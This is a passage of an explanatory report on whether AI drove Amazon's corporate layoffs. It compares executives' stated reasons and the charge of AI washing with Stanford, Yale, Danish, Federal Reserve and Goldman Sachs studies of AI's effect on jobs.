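Pandemic hiring also doesn't explain the cuts to some teams. The AGI team lost people, but Amazon formed it in 2023, after the pandemic boom. And a surge in online orders explains the hiring of warehouse workers better than the hiring of office staff. Pandemic hiring is a strong explanation for the cuts of 2022 and 2023, but a weak one for the small rounds of late 2026.

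### Amazon wants fewer layers

This explanation overlaps with Bezos's. In a January 2026 interview with The Information, Jassy said that a company that hires many people quickly almost always ends up with "a lot of different layers and managers", according to Texas Public Radio (2026). On this account, the pandemic hiring created the layers and Amazon took years to remove them, which could explain some of the delay.

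The job titles on the Washington lists only partly support this explanation. The January 2026 round fits it best, but non-managers appear to have held most of the jobs cut in both large rounds.

Delayering is therefore a good explanation for some of the management job cuts in the large rounds. Jassy's forecast and the pressure to protect profit are plausible reasons for many of the other cuts, though the public evidence cannot show how many each accounts for. The October 2026 round is harder to explain because it was small and Amazon gave little detail about it.

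### How Amazon's explanations have shifted

Amazon's leaders have emphasised different reasons at different times:

| Date | Speaker | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Jassy | An uncertain economy and a need to "streamline our costs" |
| 28 October 2025 | Galetti | Too many layers, and AI as a reason to be leaner |
| 30 October 2025 | Jassy | Culture, not mainly money or AI |
| January 2026 | Jassy and Galetti | Too many layers, which Jassy traced to fast hiring |
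| 7 October 2026 | A spokesperson | A structure better suited to Amazon's priorities |
| 7 October 2026 | Bezos, on earlier cuts | Partly pandemic hiring |
| December 2026 | A spokesperson | A structure better suited to Amazon's priorities |

Fortune (2022) reported that Jassy defended the pandemic hiring at the end of November 2022 while explaining the layoffs. Amazon had at one point hired as many as 1,400 people a day. By January 2026, he was describing fast hiring as a source of bureaucracy.

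Giving different reasons for different rounds of cuts is not suspicious in itself, since the economy changed between 2022 and 2026. The change in October 2025 is more striking because Galetti and Jassy explained the same cuts differently two days apart. Their accounts are compatible if AI made executives less willing to tolerate management layers they already disliked, but neither said so.

Grace L. reported that Amazon said AI was not to blame for the December 2026 cuts, but the spokesperson's statement in the article does not mention AI. The article also says Amazon told the Seattle outlet MyNorthwest that the cuts were part of a reduction it had already announced. If so, the reasons Amazon gave for that reduction might apply to the December cuts too.

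### The charge of AI washing

AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. Critics suspect that executives do this to look modern rather than admit to weak sales or past hiring mistakes. After Amazon's first large round of layoffs, the economist Ernie Tedeschi told Axios that companies were "under a lot of pressure" to show investors and boards that they were adopting AI.

The consultancy Oxford Economics also suggested in January 2026 that some companies were presenting layoffs as good news by blaming AI instead of over-hiring. The research firm Forrester said that month that many companies announcing AI layoffs had no tested AI system ready to do the work. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in February that some companies were blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, though he thought AI was displacing some workers. Altman has an interest in the subject, since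 public anger about lost jobs could hurt his company.

Outside reports are a partial check on a company's public statements. In autumn 2025, Goldman's investment bankers reported that 11% of their corporate clients were laying people off because of AI, according to Fortune's *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs* (2025). Among clients in technology, media and telecommunications, the share was about a third. The bankers had less reason than the companies to impress investors, but much of what they knew probably came from the companies' executives.

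Companies may also have reasons to understate AI's role. Naming AI as a cause of job cuts could anger employees, customers and politicians, and staff may resist tools they think will replace them. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. A company that is replacing people with AI can avoid some of this anger by calling the cuts a reorganisation.

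The New York Times reported in October 2025 that internal Amazon documents about warehouse robots discussed avoiding words such as "automation" and "AI" in favour of terms such as "advanced technology". Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and that it was not telling executives to avoid particular words. The documents concerned warehouses, not offices, so they do not show that Amazon hid AI's role in its corporate layoffs.

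Amazon is a poor example of AI washing. It sells AI, so it would benefit from claiming that AI had made its own offices more efficient. But Jassy played down AI's role within two days of the first large round of cuts, and the company has given other reasons for almost every round since. Amazon could instead be understating AI's role, though there is little public evidence of that.

### The Stanford study of young workers

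When a company's statements don't show whether AI caused its job cuts, studies of many employers can help. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known American study, updates research that the three Stanford economists first published in August 2025. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

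The economists sorted occupations into five equal groups by "exposure", a rating of how far AI language models could help with or take over each occupation's tasks. They then followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The young workers in exposed jobs therefore fell 19% short of where they would have been if their employment had kept pace:

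shortfall = 1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations. The economists concluded that AI had not caused widespread job losses across the economy.

Earlier versions put the relative decline at 13% and then 16%, but they used a different method that adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing the first 13% with the latest 19% exaggerates the increase. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain in *No Widespread Displacement* that, measured consistently, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

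The gap came mainly from reduced hiring. Compared with other young workers, those in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs. Amazon did almost the opposite, laying off experienced staff while planning to hire thousands of juniors. The study is therefore better evidence that AI reduces some entry-level hiring than that it caused layoffs like Amazon's. However, a 2026 study of California by Hyman and colleagues, which the Stanford economists cite, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

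The Stanford study also used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly use it as an aid. Youth employment fell where automation was common, but did not show the same pattern where people mostly used AI as an aid.

### How firm the Stanford result is

The economists call their findings descriptive, not proof that AI caused the gap. They tested how the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations changed when they accounted for other features of those occupations. The results for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points, were:

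| Feature accounted for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the result. This matters because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising rates in March 2022, which made borrowing more expensive and may have led technology companies to hire less. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked.

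Education matters much more. With all three features included, the remaining 8-point gap has a 95% confidence interval from about −19 to +3, so the true gap could be zero. A weak market for graduates could explain part of the original gap. But AI may be especially good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case accounting for education would remove some of AI's real effect.

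### Studies that found little effect

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, wrote for Brookings that they had measured how much the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Their measure, a dissimilarity index, is half the sum of the changes in each occupation's share of employment, counting rises and falls alike as positive. If programmers fell from 10% to 7% of workers and nurses rose from 5% to 8%, with no other change, the index would be 3%.

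*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Yale Budget Lab, 2025) found that the mix of occupations had changed slightly faster than in earlier periods of technological change, including the spread of the internet, but that this faster change began before AI was widely used. It also found no visible relationship between occupations' exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. In early 2026, the Budget Lab was still finding no sign of large disruption.

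Two Danish economists, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, measured AI use more directly. They linked a large survey of workers to government registers to map who used ChatGPT in eleven occupations exposed to AI, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they extended this approach to 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, using surveys from 2023 and 2024. They compared changes in pay and hours between workers who adopted AI chatbots and those who did not.

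"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the eleven occupations it studied, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time, or about one full-time job in a team of 33. But the surveys ended in 2024, before companies widely used AI agents that can complete long tasks, so the result may not hold for Amazon in 2026.

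The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the early evidence as mixed. It cites a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed hiring, especially of juniors. It also cites research on an online freelance platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Clients can drop a freelancer immediately, without the notice, severance or reorganisation that a layoff involves.

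### Federal Reserve research

In August 2025, economists at the St. Louis Fed found a moderate correlation (0.47) between an occupation's exposure to AI and the rise in its unemployment rate since 2022. But many of the exposed occupations are in technology, where companies had hired heavily during the pandemic.

The share of service firms reporting AI-related layoffs to the New York Fed rose from about 1% in its 2025 survey to 4% in August 2026. In 2025, 13% had expected to make such layoffs within six months. Fewer firms therefore seem to have made these layoffs than expected to, though the share is growing.

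The Dallas Fed found in January 2026 that young people's employment had fallen in occupations highly exposed to AI, mainly because fewer people were entering those jobs and not because of layoffs. It used national survey data, so its result gives the Stanford finding some independent support.

### Goldman Sachs's estimate

Goldman economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, Lichtenberg reported on 4 December. That averages about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.3% of the 1.5 million layoffs and dismissals in a typical US month. The count depends on employers' statements, and including or excluding Amazon's October 2025 round, in which Galetti mentioned AI, would change it by about 7%.

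It also leaves out vacancies that companies never fill. Goldman separately estimated in June 2026 that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, after allowing for jobs it created. That is more than twice the average monthly number of layoffs attributed to AI, which would fit with AI mostly reducing hiring. But the two figures come from different methods, so the difference is only a rough guide.

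Goldman also found that industries using more AI had weaker job growth, outside manufacturing, and higher unemployment. The relationship was statistically significant, but it does not show that AI caused the weakness. In August, Goldman described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", as quoted by Wilkins. In November, it expected little hiring and few layoffs for another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

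### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies cover different groups. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the Stanford sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers would reduce total employment by only about 1%. The Yale index could easily miss a change of that size, so both studies could be right.

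Goldman's finding that workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest is also compatible with Stanford's result, because older workers can suffer more after a layoff even if AI mostly affects the hiring of young people. Goldman was studying people who had already lost their jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that these people take about five weeks longer to find another.

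Measures of exposure also differ. A rating based on what AI could do may be high for an occupation in which few people use AI. Data on actual use avoid that problem, but the Claude data cover only one company's models. The Danish surveys record which workers use AI, but their method would miss young people whom employers never hired.

National surveys represent the whole country but include few young people in any one occupation. The ADP sample is much larger but overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. It also shows a wider gap than the national surveys do, and most of that difference is in education, health care and public administration. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that a study using the national Current Population Survey found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations.

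Timing is the most serious objection to blaming AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found in American unemployment insurance records that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The Stanford economists acknowledge earlier differences in their data, but reply that exposed young workers had returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and then fell below it. An earlier cause may have started the decline, and AI may have prolonged it.

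Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced hiring for some entry-level jobs. The evidence that it has caused large numbers of layoffs is much weaker, and none of the studies measured Amazon's office workforce separately.

### The missing comparison

To measure AI's effect on Amazon's headcount, one would have to compare the actual number of corporate employees with the number Amazon would have had without AI. Nobody can observe the second number. Suppose Amazon had 320,000 corporate employees before the cuts and has 295,000 now. Its workforce without AI could have been:

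| Corporate employees without AI | AI's effect on today's headcount |
|---|---|
| 310,000 | 15,000 fewer jobs |
| 295,000 | None |
| 285,000 | 10,000 more jobs |

The last case is possible because AI has helped AWS grow, and a growing business hires people. All three cases are consistent with the same 30,000 job cuts, so the number of layoffs alone cannot show whether AI reduced Amazon's workforce, even if Amazon explained every cut honestly.

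A job cut can also have more than one cause. Imagine a team of 12 that could do its work with 10 people after adopting Kiro. Its manager keeps everyone until a director asks for savings to protect the profit margin, and then cuts two jobs. The team could not have spared those two people without Kiro, but the manager would have kept them if the director hadn't asked for savings. Both cuts depended on both causes, so they can't be divided between AI and the budget.

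Comparing Amazon with other companies is a poor way to estimate what it would have done without AI, because Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are all investing heavily in AI too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out problems with comparing companies that adopt AI with those that do not. Adopters may already differ from other companies, may change their hiring before the tools arrive, and may affect jobs at their competitors.

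Amazon could make a better comparison by using its own records to track jobs, vacancies and output in the retail engineering teams that adopted "AI-native" practices and in those that did not, before and after adoption. It would have to allow for differences between early and late adopters, and for work that moved between teams. The comparison would still miss any decision to shrink all the teams at once because executives expected AI to help them.
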